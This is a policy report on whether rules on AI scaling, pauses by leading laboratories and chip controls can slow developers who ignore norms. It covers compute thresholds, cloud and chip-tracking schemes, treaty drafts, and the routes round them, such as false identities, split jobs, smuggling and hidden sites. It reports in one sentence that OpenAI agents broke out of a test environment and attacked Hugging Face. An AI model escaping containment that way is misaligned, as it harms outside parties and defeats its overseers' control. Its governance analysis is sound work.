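# How Much Rules on AI Scaling Can Slow Developers Who Ignore Them

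## Who counts as an independent AI developer, and what slowing one means

Companies have made their AI systems more capable largely by *scaling*, which means using more computing power, data and money. Some researchers fear that scaling will produce systems nobody can control, and they have proposed limits that range from disapproval among colleagues to international treaties. Most of these limits presuppose a developer who cares what colleagues think or at least obeys the law. In a 2022 forum post, one advocate of such limits considered developers who do neither, and conceded that nothing can stop completely independent actors. The advocate argued that policy can still slow them because laboratories learn from one another.

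Whether rules on AI scaling can slow a developer who ignores them depends on how independent the developer is and on what counts as slowing. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, criticised some people who worry about AI for dismissing a regulation entirely if it would miss some dangerous project. She replied that effects in the real world usually come in finite amounts. That is right, but it doesn't tell us how large the effect would be. A three-week delay and a ten-year delay both slow a developer, but only the ten-year delay would give anybody time to do much.

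In this report, an *independent developer*, or outsider, is a group that builds AI without being influenced by the research community's norms or by voluntary rules. Most of the disagreement is about chips, money and law, which this definition does not cover.

### Compute, thresholds and open models

Current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. During training, a computer runs the model on examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about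 fivefold a year.

FLOP measure how much computation a task takes. To measure the computing power available, analysts count chips and, because chips differ in speed, convert them into *H100-equivalents*. The H100 is a data-centre chip from the American firm Nvidia, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* defines the unit by processing performance relative to one H100. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, puts the world's computing power for AI at around 20 million H100-equivalents. It estimates that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used 10 to 15 percent of the operational supply at the end of 2025.

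The two units convert through time. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Suppose that training achieves 40 percent of the peak, a plausible round figure, and lasts 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds). Then a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 H100s.

That is about 0.15 percent of the world's stock, so even a small share of missing chips could matter. In practice, a laboratory needs many more, because research and experiments use most of the compute that AI companies pay for.

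A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. For treaties, Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines it as the quantity above which a violation becomes possible. Drafters can state it in total FLOP or in operations per second. Officials can count and verify compute far more easily than ideas, but compute is only a proxy for capability, and the relationship between the two keeps changing. *Algorithmic progress*, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, has run at roughly two- to sixfold a year, according to an estimate cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 did better on a range of tests. A fixed threshold also applies to more developers as budgets grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models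 will exceed compute thresholds* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall it after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model that stays on its maker's servers. The second 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A developer that cannot download a strong model may still copy part of its ability by *distillation*, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs.

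### What a developer can be independent of

The phrase "completely independent" covers at least five kinds of independence: from norms, from a country's law, from the chip supply, from other people's models and research, and from outside money and staff. Norms work through reputation and others' willingness to collaborate, so a developer who wants neither has nothing to fear from disapproval. Law works through courts and police, and applies to whatever is within a country's territory. A company may disregard its critics but still keep its offices and bank accounts in a country that can fine it, while a laboratory outside that country's jurisdiction may care a good deal about its standing among scientists there.

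Dependence on chips is different, because the supplier has power over the developer whatever the developer believes. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that anyone who wants to use AI chips must either possess them or rent time on them, and that whoever possesses a chip can generally exclude others from using it. Data and algorithms, unlike chips, can be copied by anyone at almost no cost once published. The paper also warns that restricting information may burden people who obey the law without deterring foreigners and lawbreakers. This difference matters most for an outsider, because a rule about ideas mostly depends on the outsider's cooperation, while a refusal to sell it hardware depends on the seller's.

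Two outsiders who equally disregard norms may differ in how easily they can be slowed, depending on whether they rely on models and research that leading developers have already published or on future releases. An outsider who has downloaded an open-weight model needs nothing more from its maker and can keep using it for years. But if the outsider's plans depend on next year's model, the maker can hold them up by not releasing it. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, usually through an account that the model's owner can close.

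An independent developer also needs money and scarce skilled people. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The computing alone costs about $500 million for a current frontier training run, and projections for the next generation range from $1 billion to $10 billion. Few groups have that much money without asking someone else for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. A director who ignores the research community's norms may still have to recruit from that community, and the recruits may hold those norms themselves. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US defence contract, after its employees protested, and Sastry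 and colleagues cite this as evidence that researchers can withhold their labour.

It is hard to name a developer that is independent in all five respects, which would mean making its own chips on its own machines, paying for them itself, and training its own researchers in methods it discovered without help.

### Four test cases

Outsiders differ mainly in which of these dependences they have shed. Four kinds cover most of the range.

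A *small group* consists of a few people with private means and modest equipment. It needs no investors, large staff or purpose-built data centre, and the authorities may never learn that it exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, asks governments to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, in case private citizens assemble a cluster from loose chips. Its example of a small cluster is 100 H100s, which, on the assumptions used above, would need about 79 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. A group of this size therefore cannot train a leading model from scratch and has to download and modify somebody else's. Narrow systems are an exception, because some specialised models show impressive abilities in their own domain with much less compute than frontier systems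 use, as Sastry and colleagues note.

An *outside company* has investors, employees and a legal address. It doesn't need the approval of other researchers or, if it is rich enough, their models. But it needs a chip seller or a cloud provider (a firm that rents out computing), and a court can seize what it owns. Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, illustrates the dependence on suppliers, though nothing suggests that it rejects safety norms. The company works in near-secrecy, and when FutureSearch, a forecasting service, estimated its future computing capacity, FutureSearch relied heavily on a partnership with Nvidia from July 2026. The estimate is a forecast, not a disclosure of what the company has, but it suggests that even a secretive firm would find it hard to grow without a supplier's consent.

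A *state-backed laboratory* works under the protection of a government that has accepted no limit on AI. Foreign courts cannot reach it, and money is seldom its main obstacle. Epoch AI calculated that the United States would spend about $122 billion today if it devoted to AI the share of national output that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. The equivalent for the Apollo programme is about $244 billion. Spending on that scale buys capability only if the laboratory can get chips. Some states have part of the supply at home. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten essay of July 2026, lists the Chinese firm Huawei among the few that can design AI chips and another Chinese firm, SMIC, among the few that can manufacture them. Even so, a state would find it very difficult to build an advanced chip industry without the scarce specialists whom *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements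 About AI Development* proposes to track.

A *covert project* operates inside a country that has signed an agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses the term for prohibited development that continues in secret while such an agreement is in force. The project may have a government's money and scientists behind it, but unlike a state-backed laboratory, it cannot use them openly. Financial investigators can trace large purchases, and big data centres draw a lot of power and need conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that smaller sites are harder to find because they resemble ordinary buildings and employ fewer people who might talk. The project can therefore hide more easily by staying small, but this limits its computing capacity. It doesn't need permission, but it does need secrecy and chips that it set aside before inspections began or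 that inspectors have since missed.

### A later date, a wider gap, a ceiling

Grace counts three kinds of action as slowing down dangerous AI: reducing the general speed of progress, moving effort from riskier work to other work, and halting some kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. The effect of any of these on a particular outsider is a separate question, and one can measure it in three ways.

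The simplest measure is *delay*, the extra time a policy adds before a given developer reaches a given capability. Someone who wants time to make AI safe or to pass laws will look at this first. *Lag* is the time between a leading developer reaching a capability and another developer reaching it. It matters to anyone who counts on careful developers to stay ahead, for instance so that those developers can use their own systems to defend against a reckless group's. A *ceiling* is a level of capability that an independent developer never passes, at least while the policy lasts.

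A policy can delay the outsider and still narrow the leader's lead. Suppose, for example, that without any policy the leader would reach some capability in January 2028 and the outsider would reach it a year later. Suppose also that a two-year pause by the leader would delay the outsider by one year, because the outsider relies partly on the leader's published work, and that if chip sellers refused to supply the outsider, this would delay it by six months without delaying the leader.

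| Policy | Leader arrives | Outsider arrives | Delay to outsider | Outsider's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | January 2028 | January 2029 | – | 12 months |
| Leader pauses for two years | January 2030 | January 2030 | 12 months | none |
| Sellers refuse the outsider chips | January 2028 | July 2029 | 6 months | 18 months |

The pause delays the outsider twice as long as the refusal does, and it eliminates the leader's advantage. People who disagree about whether a pause "works" may accept every number in the table but focus on different columns. Neither policy stops the outsider from getting there eventually.

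A rule that permanently held an outsider to 10²⁶ FLOP would cap its compute, but its capability would keep rising with algorithmic progress. After three years of progress at the two- to sixfold annual rate, 10²⁶ FLOP would do work that initially required 8 to 216 times as much compute. The outsider would have to learn of the better methods or find them itself, which is not guaranteed, but the cap on compute would not prevent this.

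The measures also give different results for a real proposal, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this recommended scenario, the United States and China regulate AI together, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, the two governments locate 98.5 percent of existing chips and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Developers there work under a capability ceiling that both governments raise in step, but whoever holds the other 1.5 percent is not bound by it. The scenario's team calculates that a covert project with those remaining chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate comes from a model by the plan's own advocates, and there has been no real project to check it against.

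If it is roughly right, the plan does very well on the date. It does less well on the gap, because the leaders plan to wait for years at the level of the best human experts while a hidden project could keep working to catch up. The ceiling holds only for developers whose chips the inspectors can see. Astral Codex Ten concedes that this group will not always include every developer, because once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous system, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and agreements that do not rely on trust become impossible.

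## Whether slowing the leading laboratories slows outsiders or helps them

Any limit on scaling applies first to the leading laboratories, because they do the largest training runs and governments know where they are. When those laboratories slow down, a developer who ignores the limit has less new research to copy and fewer strong models to learn from, but also stops falling further behind. People who want AI development to slow down have disagreed since at least 2022 about which effect is larger.

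### Why a slower field might slow everyone

The advocate who conceded in 2022 that nothing can stop completely independent actors wanted to slow AI mainly through disapproval. The advocate argued that clever designs and better prompts improve a system for a while, but the easy gains eventually run out and the laboratory then needs more resources such as compute, data and researchers. If the research community disapproves of a group that scales without regard for safety, fewer newcomers apply to it, fewer colleagues work with it, and investors may hesitate. The group also loses tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that researchers learn from one another and seldom write down.

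The advocate thought regulation would be easier to evade than colleagues' disapproval. If a law capped the number of parameters in a model, developers could store each parameter as a more precise number and get more out of the same count. To escape disapproval, a laboratory would have to deceive a community of experts, possibly including its own staff. A small research field can also change its habits more quickly and easily than a legislature can change its rules. Motives were another concern, since large companies have long used regulation to keep competitors out.

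One objection is that disapproval restrains only people who care about it, which gives ruthless developers an advantage. The advocate replied that laboratories build on each other's research, so competitors would have fewer insights to use if DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, scaled more slowly. The advocate had no measurements to support this initial guess. The advocate also acknowledged that a slowdown affecting everybody equally might leave the risky groups relatively better off, and proposed shunning them more strongly to remove that advantage.

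The advocate of that remedy admitted in a footnote that shunning a group makes it independent, and that cultural incentives probably have no effect on an independent group. After that, the community can only withhold recruits, joint projects and know-how. How much this slows the group depends on how badly it needs them.

Some evidence suggests that norms can influence companies that never agreed to them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, writes that many recruits join because of a responsible practice Anthropic is known for. He asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and almost without fail, he says, those companies become more interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this account. The blogger thezvi adds, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that candidates may praise the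 practice simply to look like a good fit, which would give the other companies a false idea of its importance. The pressure also reaches only companies that compete with Anthropic for the same people, so it would not affect a state-backed laboratory that recruits at home.

Grace had made a broader case in 2022, arguing that people coordinate all the time without treaties because they fear stigma, copy their neighbours or separately conclude that something is bad for them. If advanced AI is likely to kill the people who build it, good information might deter most developers, though she granted that this leaves irrational people and people with unusual values. Those are the outsiders who matter here, but some of the other steps she listed don't require their agreement. Laboratories can publish less of the research that helps others, and funders and hardware makers can withdraw. Grace also guessed,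 on what she called little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would produce a decent slowdown.

In her notes she quotes a bleaker view from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI catastrophe for many years. He thought that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, he expected five other actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the leader gaining that ability. On this view, restraint by the strongest developers only postpones the danger. Grace replied that even a couple of years would be worth having, because safety research, public opinion and diplomacy can all move in that time, and that societies have often held back technologies they disliked for longer than that. But Yudkowsky's figures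 also seem to assume that the followers would arrive on the same date whether or not the leaders had stopped, which the advocate of disapproval denied. If followers rely on the leaders' work, stopping the leaders would delay the danger by more than a year.

### What the leaders give up

In a 2023 online debate about whether to pause AI, one analyst accepted that progress at one laboratory helps the others. Laboratories share their research deliberately, by publishing papers and releasing models, and also leak it by accident. He still thought that slowing the leaders at the wrong moment would do harm. He was concerned about "crunch time", when developers have systems close to the point at which a failure would be catastrophic. Safety work is most valuable then, and a leader who is a year ahead can stop for a year to do it. If the leader has already used up that year, it cannot stop without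 letting less careful developers move ahead.

Most of his conclusions follow from this. He thought it would be great if all the leading laboratories slowed together during crunch time, but bad if they did so immediately. A single careful laboratory that slowed alone would, in his view, delay dangerous AI slightly and become irrelevant. He favoured a strong global treaty, but warned that if it collapsed, progress might be faster and involve more laboratories than before. He thought strong regulation in the United States would be good until laboratories beyond its reach took the lead. He rejected an immediate American moratorium, partly because developers might catch up with the old trend once it ended, in which case dangerous systems would arrive a little later but with less crunch time beforehand.

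The cost of slowing the leaders depends on how much of the slowdown carries over to the outsider. Suppose the leaders are *L* months ahead and each month they stand still delays the outsider by a fraction *c* of a month. A pause of *s* months delays the outsider by *cs* months and shortens the lead by (1 − *c*)*s*. The lead runs out when *s* = *L* ÷ (1 − *c*). For a lead of six months, this gives:

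| Carry-over to the outsider (*c*) | Pause that uses up the lead | Delay to the outsider by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 80% | 30 months | 24 months |

If the carry-over is 20 percent, a pause appears to help the outsider, while at 80 percent the leaders can pause for two and a half years before anyone catches up. Pausing for longer does not delay the outsider any further, because it then has nobody ahead of it to learn from. The calculation is crude because it assumes that all the leaders stop together and that the outsider slows at once. In practice, the outsider would first work through whatever the leaders had already published.

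The analyst looked for rules that would slow the leaders only a little. Governments could require developers to report incidents and large training runs, clarify who is liable for harm, and promote safety features in hardware. They could also slow foreign rivals directly with export controls, better security against theft, and restrictions on publishing research and sharing model weights. He guessed that the United States should avoid slowing its leading laboratories much. He would change his mind if foreign laboratories turned out to be further behind than he believed, or the leading laboratories less safe. He also recognized that a rule that doesn't slow good laboratories because they already do what it requires won't make them much safer.

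Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would reduce it by perhaps 1 to 2 percent. The advantage would still be about 9.8-fold, so the loss would be small. The estimate does not cover a pause, but most people who discuss a pause want both sides to join it.

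One reader of the 2023 debate disputed the idea that laboratories' progress follows a fixed course, arguing that if OpenAI had not put so much effort into language models, nobody else might have scaled them for many years. Engineers learn to run enormous clusters by running them, and chip production follows demand, so a halt at the leading laboratories would interrupt engineering experience and chip production as well as the flow of papers. The argument about OpenAI is strong for the years when most researchers doubted that scaling would work, but it is weaker now that outsiders have seen it work.

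Even a leader who expects to lose ground may have reasons to hold back. Grace sets out a game in which two players each decide whether to build a dangerous system. Building costs one unit. If anybody builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster that costs both players ten units. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes ten units from the other. One player's expected payoffs are:

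| | The other refrains | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 0 | −10 |
| **Build** | −1 | −6 |

With these payoffs, each player does best by copying the other if the chance of disaster is between 45 and 90 percent. Below that range, building is better whatever the other does, and above it, refraining is. An outsider who thinks the chance is below 45 percent will build regardless of what the leader does. A leader who is sure of this should build too, unless it puts the chance above 90 percent.

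In this game a player can only build or refrain, so Grace adds a second model in which players divide their effort between capability and safety, and half of each player's safety work also protects the other. With one set of numbers, a player facing a rival who puts everything into capability does best to put everything into safety. The rival is then certain to win, but a win by a half-safe rival is worth more to the player than an even chance of winning without safety. This result depends on the rival using the safety work, which a developer who doesn't care about safety might not do. Grace thought her models probably weren't very good, and claimed only that they make the case for racing far from obvious.

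### Restraint that depends on rivals

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the industry was coming to believe that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as quoted by Fortune (2026), and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. According to The Decoder, they asked only for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause. They treated developers who would not slow down as the reason no laboratory could do so first.

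Amodei was among the signatories, and in September he published a three-step plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first step committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, whatever other companies did. The second was common limits among companies in democratic countries, and the third was an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that outside inspection does not slow Anthropic, and that every step that would slow it depends on somebody else. Companies would need an exemption from American antitrust law even to discuss common limits.

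Amodei preferred regulation of all American frontier developers because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", a line quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. For China, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. Neither approach would do much to slow a small group that already has the weights it needs.

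This is close to the analyst's advice of 2023, except that Amodei also wanted the leaders to slow down. As recently as June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had asked for compulsory tests of models above a compute threshold and for government power to block their release. He explained in the September essay that he went further because models in 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from a pause, whereas current models provide plenty of evidence about how AI goes wrong. In the analyst's terms, Amodei believed that crunch time had come, or nearly come, and that the leaders should begin to use up their lead.

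The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that the plan asks the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead over China. The two aims are compatible if the measures against China delay it more than the United States delays itself, but that depends heavily on the chip controls. The article also describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. In one of its four cases, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. A shortage of chips does not end the sprint, which ends when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as worse than it had thought. That is discouraging if the laggard is an outsider who has heard the warnings and doesn't believe them, though fewer chips might still slow the sprint.

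Rivals also give laboratories an excuse not to slow down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recalls that Anthropic once pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, and says such a pledge "never has to be kept" because one rival never will. An outsider known to refuse can thus speed up the whole field without building anything. In the November sequel to his essay, Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to thezvi, he also granted that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Thezvi agreed, and wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. If Amodei would reject even that pause, outsiders are not his main reason for continuing.

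The events of September also tested Grace's guess about ten laboratory leaders. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of three rival laboratories backed Amodei's proposal: Demis Hassabis (DeepMind), Elon Musk (xAI) and Sam Altman (OpenAI). Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development. Several of the most relevant leaders had said they were convinced, but no common limit on speed followed.

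### The pauses of 2026

Some laboratories did stop some of their work. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also taken steps to pause training while it investigated its own incidents. It added that both companies were said to be working on more powerful models at the same time.

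Anthropic went further on 30 November. It had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the delay was at least six weeks and that small-scale internal research continued. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make its successors more capable. Amodei asked lawmakers to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every company at or near the frontier.

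Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the announcement, reports that he called the six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the proposed legal wait stopped all progress at American companies and none of the delay carried over to China, each wait would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead. The actual loss would be smaller, since companies could keep working with their older models, but it would recur with each new generation that brought a big enough improvement.

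Other developers kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker lists four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November, and Google says the last of them ranks first on one index of coding agents. On 4 November, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another index. Freedom Bunker also reports that Chinese laboratories released the weights of new flagship models in nearly every month of the year.

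This is very weak evidence that restraint helps rivals. Google and Moonshot must have done most of the work on those models before November, and Anthropic's postponed model would not have been ready by then anyway. So the pause had not yet deprived outsiders of anything Anthropic would otherwise have released. Any effect of the six-week pause on other developers would appear in 2027 and would be hard to separate from everything else that happened. The companies that paused also kept supplying the market. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models on 9 November, so outsiders who wanted to learn from the leaders had more to study in November than in August.

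Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the dates either. But the company told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed a training run by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is even partly right, the uncertainty about who leads whom, and by how many months, would be too large to show how a six-week delay affected anyone's position.

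A longer hold gives slightly better evidence. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote, in a post quoted by Tech Trenches, that this probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". No independent estimate supports this, though a laboratory would be expected to lose ground if it held back while its rivals carried on. The case doesn't show what would happen if all the leading laboratories held back. To test that, they would have to all stop releasing and publishing at the same time, for longer than the outsiders' lag, so that the outsiders ran out of things to copy.

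### Which outsider, and how good a leader

The advocate of disapproval accepted that risky groups might gain ground, and the analyst who feared wasting the lead accepted that research leaks out. They disagree about how much of an outsider's future progress comes from work the leaders have yet to do, and about whether the leaders' advantage is worth protecting.

The first of these may be changing. According to Freedom Bunker, the independent evaluator METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up to AI doing AI research, though Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. If a leader's speed comes increasingly from models it keeps to itself, outsiders gain less from that speed and lose less when the leader slows down, which weakens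 the case for slowing outsiders by slowing leaders. Amodei's remark that being ahead "accelerates the field" points the other way, since it implies that when a leader slows down, everyone else slows somewhat too.

The value of the lead depends on who holds it. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial advantage over China in compute and should not waste it. The analyst thought the leading laboratories of 2023 were relatively careful, and said he would reconsider if they proved less so. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked another company, and OpenAI's chief scientist has said that nobody can safely continue at full speed for much longer. By the analyst's own reasoning, the lead is now less valuable and a slowdown more attractive than when he wrote.

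The answer also depends on the outsider. A small group relies almost entirely on models that others release, so each month that a leading laboratory withholds its models delays the group by almost a month. The group is also too far behind to benefit if the leaders lose a few months of their lead. A state-backed laboratory with its own researchers and models a few months behind the best needs little that the leaders have not already published, so a pause by them would mostly help it catch up.

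## Whether control of chips works without the developer's consent

When the leading laboratories slow down, a developer that ignores the rules slows down only to the extent that it was learning from those laboratories. Denying it chips can slow it down even if it has its own methods and staff, and doesn't require its consent. But the companies that make chips and rent them out must agree to refuse it, or governments must order them to.

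### From the factory to the training run

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why computing power is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Chips are easy to count, they are easy to withhold, very few firms can make them, and large clusters of them are detectable because they fill big buildings and draw a lot of power. A finished model is especially hard to detect because it is only a file.

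Refusing to supply a developer with advanced chips can work because so few companies make them. Factories print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds and which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and newer, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia designed more than 90 percent of data-centre graphics processors. Those shares are several years old, and Google, Amazon and Huawei now design their own AI chips, but outside China the newer designs still depend on the same few factories. Some analysts think factories could make high-end chips without ASML's best machines, though considerably less efficiently.

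Suppose an outside company wants the 29,000 H100s that a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP requires. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, they cost about $900 million. The manufacturer knows which designer ordered the chips, and the designer knows who bought them. Either can turn down the order, and a government can block it by requiring an export licence. But once the first buyer resells the chips, the designer may not know where they are. Sastry and colleagues therefore discuss an international registry of AI chips, which would let officials track them from owner to owner.

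Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares rules on AI chips to the way the United States regulates medicines like Xanax and Adderall. The factories that make these drugs and the pharmacies that buy from them register with the government and accept inspections. The comparison is a good answer to people who think chip control would be uniquely intrusive, but it gives less reason to expect that controls would prevent leaks, because many people get both drugs without a prescription.

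If nobody will sell the company chips, it can try to rent them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers protect models from theft, record how much compute each customer uses, verify customers' identities and activities, and cut off customers who break the rules. Banks already do something similar to stop money laundering, and airlines check passengers' names and refuse to board some of them.

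From billing records and basic technical data on hardware use, a compute provider can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, without reading the customer's code. It can also work out how much compute the job has used. Without access to the code and data, it cannot tell which data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a required safety test. Providers could therefore enforce a compute threshold fairly soon, but they could not yet enforce rules about what goes into a model.

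The outsider could evade the checks by using false identities or splitting the job among several providers. Splitting it is inefficient because chips that train one model exchange data constantly, so developers usually put them in one place. But Heim and colleagues still count evasion as an unsolved problem. The outsider could also rent from a provider in a country without such checks, and Heim and colleagues think the scheme will succeed only if many countries adopt it. They want the same duties to apply to developers who own their data centres. Those developers would then have to police themselves, which a company that ignores norms can't be relied on to do.

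The United States took a first step toward such control with Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The order required companies to report the location and computing power of large clusters. It also began the process of requiring cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The customer checks did not cover Americans, so a developer in California that ignored the scaling rules could have rented chips without being checked. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

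The chip itself is the last point at which a training run can be stopped. Sastry and colleagues describe limits on how fast chips can exchange data, which would leave a chip useful for small jobs but make a large cluster bad at training one model. Chips could also be built to stop working when an authority withdraws permission, or to block a very large run until several parties have approved it. Some of these ideas still need fundamental research, and none would affect chips already in use unless somebody could modify those chips.

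| Step | Who can see it | Who can refuse | What gets past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making chips | Designer and factory | Both, or a government that licenses exports | Factories in a country that does not cooperate |
| Selling chips | Designer, first buyer, a registry if one existed | The seller | Resale and smuggling |
| Renting chips | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | False identities, divided jobs, providers abroad |
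| Training | Owner of the site, inspectors, devices on the chips | Whoever controls the permission | Hidden sites and older chips |
| Running a finished model | Often only the user | Often nobody | Almost any small user who has the weights |

The last row shows why Sastry and colleagues want governments to regulate development as well as use. Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it, and engineers can often shrink the model so that it needs even less. Once the weights are public or stolen, governments can use chip control to find only those who run the model on a very large scale.

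These controls would therefore most affect the outside company, which needs thousands of chips and has to get them from a supplier. They would barely affect a small group that modifies a downloaded model. They can cut off a state-backed laboratory from foreign suppliers, but domestic customer checks will not stop it if its own government wants it to succeed.

### Two designs for a whole system

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would not. People could keep using existing models. The largest runs today use at least a hundred times the 10²⁴ limit, and even the open-weight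 models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, at about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have exceeded it.

The coalition behind the agreement, led by the United States and China, would locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory. It would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000. At 40 percent of their peak speed, they would take about 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP and about five years to perform 10²⁴. An outsider who stayed within the chip limit could therefore evade the monitoring quite easily, but would need years to do what the agreement bans.

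Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors would first check whether chips were training new models or running old ones. They would need physical access until developers had built tamper-resistant devices that could do part of the work. For the medium-sized runs, they would also check that developers used only approved methods. The agreement restricts research as well, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers achieve with smaller runs what the ban on large runs was meant to prevent.

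The MIRI researchers insist on worldwide enforcement because a narrower deal would gain little time. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses of how long others would need to reach the present frontier, not to build superintelligence.

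Plan A, recommended in *AI 2040*, appeared on 9 July 2026 and begins with much the same work on chips. As Astral Codex Ten describes the plan, the two governments order the few chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors to check that they do. The governments find the big data centres by their size and power use, trace most of the remaining chips through sales records, and move those chips to the inspected sites.

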